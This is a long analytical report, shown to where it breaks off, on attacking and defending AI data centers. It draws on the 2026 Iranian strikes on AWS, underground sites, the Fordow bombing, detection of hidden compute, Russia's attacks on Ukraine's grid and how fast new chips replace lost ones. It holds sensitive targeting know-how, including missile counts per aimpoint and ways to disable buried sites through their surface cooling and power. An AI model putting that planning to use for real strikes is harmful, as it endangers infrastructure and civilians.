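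The 2026 attacks don't give planners a value for *p*, the chance that one weapon does the required damage, because AWS reported the drones that hit its sites but not how many Iran launched at them. For example, *p* would be high if Iran launched three drones and all three hit, but low if it launched 33 and air defenses shot down thirty.

Iran also had the advantage of being close to its targets. Dubai and Bahrain are within about 250 kilometers of its coast, while most known American compute is thousands of kilometers from China. Cheap drones can't cover that distance, although an attacker could launch them from near the target, as Ukraine did against Russian air bases in 2025.

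Because of its size, a large AI campus would probably also take more hits to disable than the data centers Iran struck. AWS opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its Emirati region in 2022 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*), so both were planned before the rush to build giant AI campuses. A large campus has many halls, often with separate power and cooling equipment, so damage that shuts down one hall might leave the others running.

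A frontier AI project might not recover from an attack as quickly as AWS's customers did. AWS had plenty of capacity elsewhere for Careem and a few banks, but a developer that lost a campus with 200,000 chips would have to find a similar number when chips are scarce. Data loss would be less of a problem, because checkpoints kept at another site would preserve nearly all of the training, whereas some of AWS's customers lost everything they had stored.

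A strike can therefore delay a site for much longer than it delays the site's users. The March strikes delayed the sites by well over the six months that Delaney uses as the mark of successful sabotage, but Careem was back the next day. An AI developer's delay could fall anywhere between the two, depending mostly on how many spare chips it had elsewhere.

The attacks provide even less evidence about destroying chips. AWS has not published how many servers survived, and data can become inaccessible even if the processors survive. CSIS called the damage "moderate" in March, when the disruption was already extensive. The later loss of data suggests that CSIS understated the damage, but it doesn't show that most of the hardware was beyond repair.

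Bahrain also shows what repeated attacks can do. The cloud region there still had working zones after the first strike and went offline only after the disruption in April. Continued fighting then made repairs slow and risky. An attacker who can keep returning may cause a long delay with modest damage, but Bahrain does not show what a single limited strike followed by a ceasefire would do.

### What companies and governments changed

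The biggest change under discussion is to G42's AI campus near Abu Dhabi, which was supposed to have 5 gigawatts of capacity on 26 square kilometers. Officials now want to spread most of that capacity across the Emirates, people familiar with the plans told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times). The change isn't final, and G42 says work is proceeding as planned. If the change goes ahead, it will be a clear case of dispersal for protection, whereas American and Chinese companies have spread out mainly to find power or cut costs.

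The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, is expected to stay where it is, with added protection. According to Reuters' sources, the redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably also blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. Officials are also considering putting some facilities underground.

Dispersal makes air defense more expensive. The Emirates could group interceptors around one campus, but ten distant sites would need ten groups, or some sites would be left undefended. The government would have to choose between a few well-defended targets and many weakly defended ones.

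Defenses for data centers range from cheap drone nets and jammers to expensive systems that shoot down incoming weapons, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Operators can also store spare parts to repair damage faster. G42 and the Saudi AI company Humain have announced plans to harden their sites but have given no details. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told EnterpriseAM that protection is possible but expensive, and that the economics of building in the Gulf now look more uncertain.

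Insurance costs have risen sharply. CSIS suggests that the US government could act as a backup insurer if ordinary policies don't cover acts of war. It also wants the government to declare that it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States, which would extend a form of deterrence to data centers abroad.

Oracle has become more secretive about its data centers. An executive told The National that it had opened "a couple of new ones" in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia in the six months to October, but the company is reluctant to say where they all are (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026). He also said that customers were asking about "digital embassies", which let them move their systems to another country while keeping legal control of them. Banks and other regulated customers would need official approval to do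 this.

Despite the attacks, work has generally continued on more than $100 billion of major AI projects in the Gulf, and Microsoft said in September that it would invest over $10 billion in the region by 2030. But a consultant told EnterpriseAM that boards have become more cautious about further commitments. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened "enforcement" against governments and companies in the region that give money, land or energy to AI firms he accuses of aiding attacks on Iran.

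OpenAI's plans are less clear. G42's data center division expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts of the Stargate campus by the end of 2026. But the Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the full 5 gigawatts, had not signed a lease. The campus could give OpenAI a large reserve of chips outside the United States, but Iran could strike them much more easily than chips in Ohio or Texas.

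## Hardened, underground and hidden data centers

Ordinary data centers are designed to survive fires, storms and power failures, but not bombs. Officials are considering a redesign of G42's campus near Abu Dhabi that would combine several kinds of protection, which stop different weapons and differ enormously in price.

### From spare equipment to reinforced concrete

The cheapest measures are spare equipment and space between buildings. If a hall needs ten cooling units and has twelve, it can lose any two and keep running. The extra units add 20 percent to the cost of cooling, but far less to the cost of the campus, because chips cost much more than cooling. Large operators already buy spares to guard against breakdowns. Space between buildings keeps one explosion from damaging two of them. But neither measure stops a weapon, and an attacker with enough weapons can hit the spares too.

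Blast walls stop fragments and some of the blast from a near miss. Nets and cages can catch small drones or make them explode too early. Ukraine has put both around electrical equipment. They are cheap by the standards of a data center, but they won't stop a direct hit from a cruise missile. Walls around cooling equipment must also let air flow.

Air defense can stop cruise missiles and some ballistic missiles. An American Patriot battery costs a little over $1 billion with its interceptors, less than 4 percent of the $30 billion price of G42's first gigawatt. But armies own nearly all such systems and also need them for cities and air bases. Batteries can also run out of interceptors. If a battery has 40 ready to fire and uses two on each incoming missile, it can engage 20 missiles before reloading. An attacker that fired 30 at once would get ten through even if the battery stopped all 20.

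Reinforced concrete protects against drones, fragments and many ordinary bombs, but much less against bombs designed to penetrate it. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition destroyed or badly damaged 375 of Iraq's 594 hardened aircraft shelters. The extra cost of hardening a data center might be tolerable. If the buildings made up a tenth of the cost of a campus, tripling their price would add 20 percent to the total.

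Delay may be a bigger obstacle than cost. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists and visited data centers with former special forces operators. They conclude that security "can't be bolted on later" and that essential infrastructure takes years to obtain. Delaney lists hardened underground data centers as one way American AI development could continue under attack, but adds that building such defenses might give China time to catch up.

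### Data centers inside mountains

Tencent has the best-known underground data center in China, in the Gui'an New Area of Guizhou. It dug more than 30,000 square meters of tunnels into a hill 100 meters high, according to the South China Morning Post. The tunnels have five entrances, each about 15 meters high. But most of the data center is outside the hill. Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) gives the total area as about 470,000 square meters and the capacity as 300,000 servers, with one-sixth of the servers in the tunnels.

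Elsewhere, companies have mostly reused old mines and bunkers. Data Center Dynamics' *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou* attributes the interest in such sites to physical security and natural cooling, and mentions Cold War bunkers, missile silos and a disused Norwegian mine. These sites are small compared with a frontier AI campus.

| Underground site | Origin | Approximate power underground | Share of a 1-gigawatt campus |
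|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Gui'an, China | New tunnels | 25 megawatts, assuming 500 watts per server | 2.5% |
| Iron Mountain, Boyers, Pennsylvania | Limestone mine | On the order of 10 megawatts | 1% |
| Lefdal, Norway | Olivine mine | Over 200 megawatts if the operator fills it | 20% |

A deep fjord next to Lefdal supplies it with cold water. Lefdal houses Olivia, a Norwegian national supercomputer with about 300 NVIDIA AI processors, enough to fill four or five racks at the standard 72 per rack.

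A one-gigawatt campus has about 6,300 racks. If each needs five square meters, including the aisles, they would take up about 31,500 square meters, roughly the area of Tencent's tunnels. Floor space therefore does not keep these sites small, and the difficulty would be cooling the racks.

### Heat has to leave the mountain

A data center turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so a one-gigawatt site produces nearly a gigawatt of heat. At the ratio Epoch AI uses for peak power, about 700 megawatts comes from the computing equipment, and most of the rest from cooling and electrical losses. The owner could put the chillers outside the mountain but would still have to move the computers' heat out of it.

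The flow of air or water needed to carry heat away is

flow = power / (density × heat capacity × temperature rise).

Water absorbs about 4.2 million joules per cubic meter for each degree Celsius it warms. If cooling water warms by 10 degrees, removing a gigawatt of heat requires 24 cubic meters per second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool about every 100 seconds. Air holds far less heat, so the flow would have to be thousands of times larger.

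| How a 1-gigawatt site sheds its heat | Flow needed | What has to be outside |
|---|---|---|
| Air warmed by 10°C | 83,000 cubic meters per second | Ventilation openings |
| River, lake or sea water warmed by 10°C | 24 cubic meters per second | Water intake and outlet |
| Evaporation in cooling towers | 0.4 cubic meters per second | Cooling towers and a water supply |

Cooling with air alone would take about 80 ventilation tunnels, each with a cross-section of 100 square meters and a steady wind of 10 meters per second. Evaporative cooling uses the least water, but its equipment is the most conspicuous. The surrounding rock would absorb little of the heat, because heat spreads only a couple of meters into rock in a month. A reservoir inside the mountain could provide temporary cooling. About 43,000 cubic meters of cold water, or 17 Olympic pools, would absorb a gigawatt of heat for an hour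 while warming by 20 degrees.

The site also needs power lines or generators, fiber connections and entrances, and all of these reach the surface somewhere. Burial therefore protects the chips much better than it protects the site's operation. If the cooling fails, the chips switch themselves off to avoid damage, and the company can recover them if it can reopen the entrances.

Burial is more practical for smaller sites. A 50-megawatt site could hold about 22,500 GPUs and would need a twentieth as much cooling as a gigawatt campus. Twenty such sites would have as much total power as the campus, and a developer could train one model across them using methods that Google and others have tested. But the developer would have to find twenty suitable mountains or mines and build power and cooling at each.

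Data centers in orbit would have a similar problem, since a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A one-gigawatt data center would need almost a square kilometer of two-sided radiators at 50°C and about three square kilometers of solar panels. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, attributes interest in orbital data centers to shortages of power, land and water on Earth, and to cyber and geopolitical risks. The first launches were tiny. In May 2025 China launched 12 computing satellites that were together at most about as fast as five H100 chips, and in November the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100.

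### The 2025 strike on Fordow

The best evidence on attacking a deeply buried site comes from Fordow, the Iranian uranium enrichment plant that Long analyzed after its existence became public in 2009. It lies under roughly 80 to 90 meters of rock. On June 22, 2025, after nine days of Israeli air attacks on Iran, American forces bombed Fordow and two other nuclear sites.

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that more than 125 aircraft took part. Seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 Massive Ordnance Penetrators, 30,000-pound bombs that explode deep underground. Twelve were dropped on Fordow and two on the enrichment site at Natanz. A submarine fired more than two dozen Tomahawk missiles at the third site, near Isfahan.

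A B-2 carries two of these bombs, so Fordow alone took six bombers. The United States has 19. Even if all of them could fly on the same night, their 38 bombs would be enough for only three sites at 12 bombs each. American planners had also studied Fordow for years. Caine described an analyst at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency who began working on this one target in 2009 and spent more than 15 years on it with a colleague. Planners are unlikely to know a new data center nearly as well, since a company can build one in a year or two.

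Assessments of the damage differed widely. President Trump immediately said that the strike had "obliterated" the enrichment sites. In a leaked early report, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated with low confidence that the strike had delayed Iran's program by a few months. CIA director John Ratcliffe said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and in July a Pentagon spokesman estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

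They were partly answering different questions. Fordow could be wrecked while the program recovered quickly with equipment and material from elsewhere. Later American and Iranian statements agreed that the damage at Fordow was severe. But at the end of 2025 IAEA inspectors still had not entered the plant, and they could not account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Iran had before the war. The United States had probably ruined the plant, but it still could not say how long it had delayed the program.

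An AI data center under the same mountain might withstand shaking better than Fordow's centrifuges, because servers are sturdier. Centrifuges spin extremely fast and break easily when shaken, which is one reason Grossi expected heavy damage. An explosion inside the halls would destroy servers too. The data center would also be more exposed than Fordow because a gigawatt campus would need extensive outdoor cooling. Fordow needed almost none, since centrifuges use very little electricity.

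### Stopping a site without reaching the chips

In a functional defeat, the attacker cuts off something the buried chips need from outside, such as cooling, power, network connections or access, without attacking the chips themselves. The attacker can do this with ordinary cruise missiles instead of the 30,000-pound bombs that only a few bombers can carry.

Suppose a buried campus depends on six groups of surface equipment. At the earlier rate of three missiles per aimpoint, the attacker would need 18 missiles, which would cost about $47 million at the price of a JASSM. This strike would also be easier to assess than one on the racks inside the mountain, which can't be seen from above, because infrared images can show whether the site is still giving off heat.

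Functional defeat leaves the chips in place. If the owner can replace the surface equipment in three months, an attacker that wants a six-month delay has to strike again at least once. The owner can shorten the delay by keeping spare equipment in the tunnels. Functional defeat therefore suits an attacker that can strike repeatedly, as Iran did in Bahrain. Burial doesn't necessarily increase the number of weapons needed to shut down a site, but it makes it much harder to cause a lasting loss.

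### What gives a hidden site away

A government might prefer to hide its chips, but hiding a gigawatt-scale data center is very difficult, even underground. If Tencent's tunnels are 15 meters high with two floors, digging them produced about 225,000 cubic meters of rock, or 15,000 truckloads of 15 cubic meters each. Power lines and heat could still reveal a finished site. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list geophysical sensing as a way to detect underground construction, but caution that it may not distinguish a data center from other tunnels.

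Construction is often the first sign of an above-ground data center. Epoch AI says it found an Amazon data center in Mississippi by looking for freshly cleared land in satellite images and comparing the new buildings with those at an Amazon site it already knew.

Smaller sites are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates the size below which each detection method stops working.

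| Size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | What is visible from outside | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 megawatts | Very large cooling plant | Hard to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building | Good, unless the owner hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Very poor |

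The 10-megawatt threshold comes mainly from a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below, but only four were below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Data centers below the threshold will also be able to hold more computing power over time. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and report that chips' computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same amount of computing would need less than 10 megawatts in about five and a half years.

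Electricity records can reveal a large load that hardly changes between day and night, but other businesses, such as cryptocurrency mines, use power in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts, the largest at 500 megawatts. A hidden data center could pass for one of these. It could also avoid the grid by running on its own reactor. Scher and Thiergart note that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

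Sales records offer a way to check for hidden data centers without finding the buildings. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Smuggling makes the records less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The upper figure equals China's official total for the end of that year, although that total may already include many of the smuggled chips.

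### How an unknown reserve affects a strike

The most specific estimate of how much compute could be hidden comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In Plan A, a scenario the group published in 2026, the United States and China agree to inspect each other's AI chips. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group says its members had different intuitions about this and remain very uncertain.

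If the world's stock kept doubling every seven and a half months after January 2026, it would have reached about 38 million H100-equivalents by November. At the same percentages, 38,000 to 530,000 H100-equivalents could then be hidden. The lower figure is a little less than the average large Chinese center holds, and the upper one is close to the average for the five largest American sites in June. Without an agreement, outsiders would have less access to sales records and buildings, so more could be hidden.

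Even a small reserve matters to an attacker that wants to prevent any further frontier training. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s could complete a recent frontier training run of 10^26 calculations in about 29 days. A site with 10,000 H100s, which is near the limit of what satellites reliably detect, would take about 290 days.

The AI Futures Project is less worried about a reserve of this size. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, reports that the group calculated a project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. But Plan A also severely limits algorithmic progress. Without such limits, researchers could keep finding ways to do more with the chips left after a strike.

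More missiles can't remove this uncertainty or make up for a wrong list of targets. The uncertainty remains even if the rival has no hidden cluster, as long as the attacker can't rule one out.

Inspections could reduce the doubt about hidden data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes visits to suspect sites, checks for hidden rooms in declared data centers, and access to the records of companies that supply specialized data center equipment. However, a government that expects an attack has good reason to refuse, because inspectors looking for a hidden reserve would also be compiling a better list of targets.

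## Cutting the power: lessons from Russia's attacks on Ukraine's grid

An AI campus stops working without electricity, whether its chips are in an ordinary building or under a mountain. An attacker could therefore attack the power system instead of the data centers. Russia has been trying to disable Ukraine's power system since October 2022. By February 2026 it had carried out 5,796 strikes on the grid, according to a Green Deal Ukraina study described in UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*. The grid was still working in December 2026, but Kyiv and the surrounding region had no power for up to 20 hours a day, as Дунина (2026) reports in *20 часов без света — еще не предел*.

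### Four years of attacks

In the first winter, Russia fired large waves of cruise missiles and drones, often a week or two apart. The worst blackout came on November 23, 2022, when Russia launched about 70 missiles. Ukraine said it shot down 51 of them. Every nuclear plant under Ukrainian control lost its connection to the grid, and most of the country's customers lost power. A day later the system could meet only about half of demand.

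Before the invasion, Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts of power plants that could run on demand, according to *Ukraine’s energy security* (2025), by the International Energy Agency (IEA). It lost half of that in the first year of the war. Bombing caused only part of the loss, because Russian troops also captured several plants, including the six-gigawatt Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

Between March and August 2024, Russia launched nine large waves of attacks on Ukraine's power system. Global Issues' *Russian attacks on Ukraine energy set to push 500,000 people out* (2024) reports that the August 26 wave involved more than 100 missiles and 100 drones, and that the grid operator had to cut power nationwide to keep the system stable. Cyprus Mail's *Russian attacks on Ukraine power grid probably violate humanitarian law, says UN* (2024) reports that cities had hours-long power cuts for weeks after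 each wave. The IEA warned that Ukraine could be 6 gigawatts short the following winter, with demand peaking at 18.5 gigawatts. But the winter was mild, demand peaked at 16.5 gigawatts, and repair crews had restored 3 gigawatts before it began.

The winter of 2025–26 was harder. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, reports that Russia aimed 300 missiles and more than 7,000 drones at the national grid operator's facilities between January 1 and February 24. That is an average of five or six missiles and about 127 drones a day. Over the whole heating season, attacks damaged or destroyed about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, more than half of what Ukraine had when the season began.

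| When | Power plant capacity available | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the invasion | about 38 gigawatts | |
| After the first year | about 19 gigawatts | Occupation and attacks |
| End of spring 2024 | 12 gigawatts | Attacks on power plants |
| Before winter 2024–25 | about 15 gigawatts | Repairs |
| October 2025 (expected) | 17.6 gigawatts | Repairs and new plants |
| Low point of winter 2025–26 | 10.5 to 12 gigawatts | Attacks |

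The last row comes from Green Deal Ukraina and the others from the IEA, and the two may not count exactly the same plants. Official Ukrainian figures can sound worse than those in the table. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity*, the energy minister said in August 2026 that Russia had destroyed or damaged more than 80 percent of capacity since 2022. His figure starts from a larger prewar total and includes damaged plants that crews have since repaired.

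Some outages that winter lasted more than 24 hours. About 6,000 of Kyiv's 11,000 centrally heated apartment buildings lost heat for days at a time on several occasions, affecting some 2 million people.

By mid-March 2026, Ukraine had days with no restrictions on household power. In the autumn, Russia concentrated its attacks on regional networks. President Zelensky said in November that Ukraine was generating more electricity than it used but couldn't deliver enough of it to Kyiv and several other regions, according to Outlook India's *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity*. On November 3, Russia hit facilities in ten regions, and the grid operator called it one of the largest attacks of the war, according to UA.News' *Today, the Russians carried out the largest-scale attack on the energy sector* (2026).

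For the rest of the winter, the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group forecasts a power shortage of up to 2.6 gigawatts if Russia does little new damage to power plants. If attacks intensify, it expects a shortage of up to 5.7 gigawatts, with too little power in 68 percent of hours, as reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW*.

### When the system came closest to collapse

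A grid can run short of electricity without collapsing. Supply and demand have to match from second to second. If several plants fail at once, the remaining plants can disconnect automatically to avoid damage, and the failure spreads. Operators try to prevent this by cutting off some customers, so blackouts often mean that the operator still has control.

Ukraine's grid came closest to complete collapse on November 23, 2022, when the country's nuclear plants went offline. On January 31, 2026, failures spread across seven regions and into Moldova, but the rest of the grid kept running. At the low point that winter, Ukraine could generate and import at most 13 to 14.5 gigawatts, while peak demand was an estimated 18 gigawatts. The operator would have had to leave between a fifth and a little over a quarter of that demand unmet.

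An attack with 70 missiles caused the widest blackout. A much larger campaign three years later did not cause another as wide, but Ukraine had spent those years preparing. A first strike on an unprepared grid could therefore have a dramatic effect, although Ukraine reconnected its nuclear plants within days of the 70-missile attack.

### Why the grid kept working

Repair was one of the main reasons. Ukraine's crews have learned to work quickly, and the country has built up reserves of vital equipment (EU Institute for Security Studies, EUISS, 2026). OSW says that crews can usually repair drone damage in several hours to half a day. Repairs around Kyiv were taking four days in November 2026 (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*). Crews have to leave the site whenever an air alert sounds. DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, still restored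 power to nearly 8 million households in November, though that number may count households twice if they lost power twice (UA.News, 2026, *DTEK Explains the Increase in Power Outages in Kyiv*).

Power plants take much longer to repair than lines. EUISS estimates that Ukraine restored only about 5 of more than 25 gigawatts of lost generating capacity in two years. Skilled workers are scarce, and people interviewed for the Green Deal Ukraina study estimated that critical facilities were short of staff by 25 to 30 percent.

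Imports made up part of the difference. Ukraine joined the European grid in March 2022, weeks after the invasion. In February 2026 it imported 1.26 million megawatt-hours, an average of nearly 1.9 gigawatts. Imports covered about 20 percent of its consumption that winter. But Ukraine's internal lines can't carry enough power from the western border to the east, where the shortages are worst.

The IEA considers air defense the best protection. Ukraine has been fairly successful at shooting down drones and cruise missiles, but only Patriot interceptors can stop Russian ballistic missiles. Ukraine needs the PAC-3 type for this and has received about 650 since 2022, according to OSW. In the first two weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States and its partners fired more PAC-3s than the manufacturers can build in a year.

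Protective structures help mainly against drones. Ukraine started with sandbags, stone-filled baskets and nets, then added reinforced concrete around the most important equipment. The IEA says these structures and air defense together repelled some attacks in 2025, but it gives no success rate. Most drones carry too small a warhead to destroy a large facility alone, but in September 2025 a group of 19 severely damaged a power plant that Ukraine had just rebuilt after an attack the year before. Concrete structures are also slow and expensive to build. Mukhina reports that only a third of Ukraine's transformers had protective structures by November 2026.

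Small, scattered power plants have helped less than Ukraine hoped. For 2026 the government planned 1.5 gigawatts of them and 4 gigawatts of repairs to existing plants. Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, a former head of the grid operator, says a network of small plants and batteries would be dozens of times harder to find and destroy, but he calls the program "effectively a failure" (UNIAN, *Сонячної та вітрогенерації все більше*, 2026, summarizing a *Foreign Policy* article). No Ukrainian health facility can run entirely without the grid, even for a few hours. *The staying power of Ukrainian lights* (Jermalavičius, Rõigas and colleagues, 2025) concludes that small plants can make a country more resilient but can't fully replace a large grid.

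### Why Iraq and Serbia lost power faster

The American-led coalition attacked Iraq's power system on the first night of the 1991 Gulf War, and Baghdad went dark within hours. By the end of the 43-day war, about 88 percent of Iraq's generating capacity was out of service, according to the US Air Force's postwar survey. A Harvard team that visited Iraq that spring found output at roughly a quarter of its prewar level.

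NATO cut power to about 70 percent of Serbia in one night in May 1999, using weapons designed to interrupt the supply without destroying the equipment. Engineers restored most of it within about a day. NATO attacked again and later switched to explosive bombs, which caused longer outages.

Both attackers could fly over the country almost at will, drop guided bombs and strike again when power was restored. Russia has never had that freedom over most of Ukraine, so it has relied on missiles and drones launched from far away. Iraq was also a smaller target, with about a quarter of Ukraine's prewar capacity, and could not import power to make up the loss.

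The length of the wars also matters, because Iraq and Serbia had only weeks to adapt, while Ukraine has had years. Neither earlier war shows whether an attacker could have kept a country without power for six months despite determined repairs, although Iraq's slow recovery suggests that heavy damage can last that long without further attacks.

### Backup power for a gigawatt

A hospital or telephone exchange needs a few megawatts at most, so it can run on diesel generators for days. A one-gigawatt AI campus running on generators would burn about 6.5 million liters of diesel a day, enough to fill more than 200 tanker trucks, or about 160,000 tonnes a month. At the height of the winter, Ukraine imported nearly a million tonnes of petrol and diesel a month, partly to run generators. A single campus would have needed about a sixth of that amount.

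Batteries can run a large AI campus for minutes, not days. In 2025 DTEK opened six battery sites that together store 400 megawatt-hours, enough to power 600,000 homes for two hours or a gigawatt campus for 24 minutes. That is long enough to save a checkpoint and shut the chips down in an orderly way, or to start generators.

On-site gas plants make a much bigger difference. American developers began building them because grid connections were taking too long. xAI, for instance, started its first Memphis data center partly on gas turbines, backed by large batteries. A campus that can generate all its own electricity could keep running through a regional blackout for as long as gas arrived. An attacker would then have to strike the campus's power plant or its gas supply.

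Ukraine's gas system suggests that a fuel supply can recover from heavy attacks. Strikes in October 2025 temporarily cut gas production by 40 to 60 percent, but OSW reports that full-year production fell by only about 7 percent. However, Ukraine's gas network had large underground reserves and pipelines from several neighbors, while a campus may depend on one pipeline.

On-site generation also simplifies the attacker's choice in one respect, because cutting the power now means attacking the data center campus. Striking an on-site plant may still harm fewer outsiders than striking the public grid.

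### Who loses power first

An attack on the public grid reduces the supply of electricity, but the defender decides who gets the rest. Ukraine's crews give priority to critical infrastructure. A government that considered its AI project vital to national security could give data centers the same priority.

A hypothetical region uses 20 gigawatts of power, 2 of them at AI campuses. If an attacker removes half the supply, the government can still give the campuses their full 2 gigawatts and share the other 8 among customers who want 18. As long as the lines to the campuses work, the attacker would have to remove more than 90 percent of the region's power to force a cut at the campuses, by which point everyone else would have none.

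A government might instead prioritize homes over data centers. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires many large new electricity users to let grid operators disconnect them in an emergency. Disconnecting a gigawatt campus would be tempting because it could keep many homes supplied. The effect of a grid attack on AI therefore depends on a political decision that the attacker doesn't control.

Civilian harm is certain in either case, and an attacker that chose to hit the grid to limit casualties could cause more of them. In Ukraine, people who lost electricity also lost water, lifts and heating, and Outlook India cites a UN finding that hundreds of thousands of people went without heat for weeks in temperatures below −20°C. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine found reasonable grounds to believe that parts of the 2024 campaign violated humanitarian law.

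A nationwide campaign against either of the leading AI powers would also be enormous. Peak demand in the United States was about 760 gigawatts in July 2025, 42 times Ukraine's 18. China's was over 1,500 gigawatts, more than 80 times Ukraine's. If the number of weapons grew in proportion, matching Russia's 300 missiles of early 2026, leaving out its drones, would take about 12,600 missiles against the United States and 25,000 against China. This scaling is crude, since damage to a few important places can spread through a large grid. But the United States had only about 5,400 of its two main long-range missiles left after the war with Iran. And Russia's 300 missiles, together with thousands of drones, did not bring down Ukraine's grid.

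China lacks the long-range conventional missiles for such a campaign against the United States. Hackers could attack the grid from anywhere, but they have had limited success so far. A Russian cyberattack in December 2015 cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for up to six hours.

### Time lost and equipment lost

A power cut leaves the chips undamaged, so it delays a training run by roughly the length of the outage. If a campus with no generation of its own had power for only four hours a day, as the worst-hit parts of the Kyiv region did in December 2026, it would lose about five months of computing over six months. That loss would still fall short of Delaney's six-month threshold, and the developer could shift some work to other sites.

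Frequent outages wear out equipment. OSW expects failures on Ukraine's grid to increase because repeated switching strains the equipment, and a campus's electrical and cooling systems could wear out in a similar way.

Transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and users, are the hardest part of a damaged power supply to replace quickly. Manufacturers build large ones to order, and American buyers in the mid-2020s commonly waited two to four years. AI companies added to the backlog by ordering them for new campuses. DiXi Group explains that few foreign spares fit Ukraine's grid because much of its equipment dates from Soviet times.

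Power can be restored before replacement equipment arrives from the factory. Ukraine has moved equipment from quieter places, used donated parts and drawn on reserves. The IEA recommends keeping some of these reserves in neighboring countries so that Russia can't attack all of them. A campus owner could buy spares in advance for a few million dollars each, a tiny part of the cost of the campus. But if several campuses lost power at once, they would all need spares, and so would the towns around them.

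### What a six-month power campaign would take

Instead of mounting a nationwide campaign, an attacker could cut power to each AI campus separately. This would harm fewer people, but the attacker would lose the supposed advantage of attacking the power system, since it would again have to find and strike every site. It would also have to return whenever a site got its power back.

Suppose a country has ten large campuses, and an attacker needs six missiles to disable the grid connection and on-site generators at each. The attacker wants to keep all ten without power for 180 days.

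| Time the owner needs to restore power | Strikes on each campus | Missiles for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 45 | 2,700 |
| 30 days | 6 | 360 |
| 60 days | 3 | 180 |
| 90 days | 2 | 120 |

A single attack on the data centers themselves would take 180 missiles, at the earlier example's rate of three missiles for each of six aimpoints per campus. With these invented numbers, cutting the power takes fewer missiles only if repairs last more than 60 days, whereas repairs around Kyiv were taking four. A first strike on unprepared owners might make repairs take more than 60 days, but later strikes would face owners with spare parts, practiced crews and better defenses.

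The attacker would also need aircraft or missiles within range for the whole six months, and a way to tell which campuses had regained power. Russia has kept up such a campaign because it was already fighting a full-scale war. A government that wanted only to slow a rival's AI project would have to keep attacking the rival's territory for half a year, which the rival would find hard to distinguish from a war.

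In six months, an owner that expected more strikes could also ship the racks to other halls, and the attacker would have to find them again.

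## Chip factories compared with installed chips as targets

An attack that destroys a data center or cuts its power affects only chips that companies have already installed. New chips arrive every week from fabs, memory factories and the packaging plants that join processors to memory. An attacker can target the stock of installed chips, the flow of new ones, or both.

### How quickly new chips replace lost ones

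Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The five largest American sites held 3 million H100-equivalents in June, so three months of one company's shipments could replace two-thirds of their compute.

The growth rate determines how long full replacement takes. Suppose a country's installed compute, S, doubles every T months. Without an attack, the country would have S × 2^(t/T) after t months, so the new chips add S × (2^(t/T) − 1). If a strike destroys a fraction f of the stock and the same new chips still arrive, the country has

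S × (1 − f) + S × (2^(t/T) − 1) = S × (2^(t/T) − f).

This equals the original S after

t = T × log₂(1 + f).

If a strike destroyed 90% of installed chips (f = 0.9), the country would return to its old level in about 0.93 of one doubling time. Even if the strike destroyed every chip, recovery would take exactly one doubling time.

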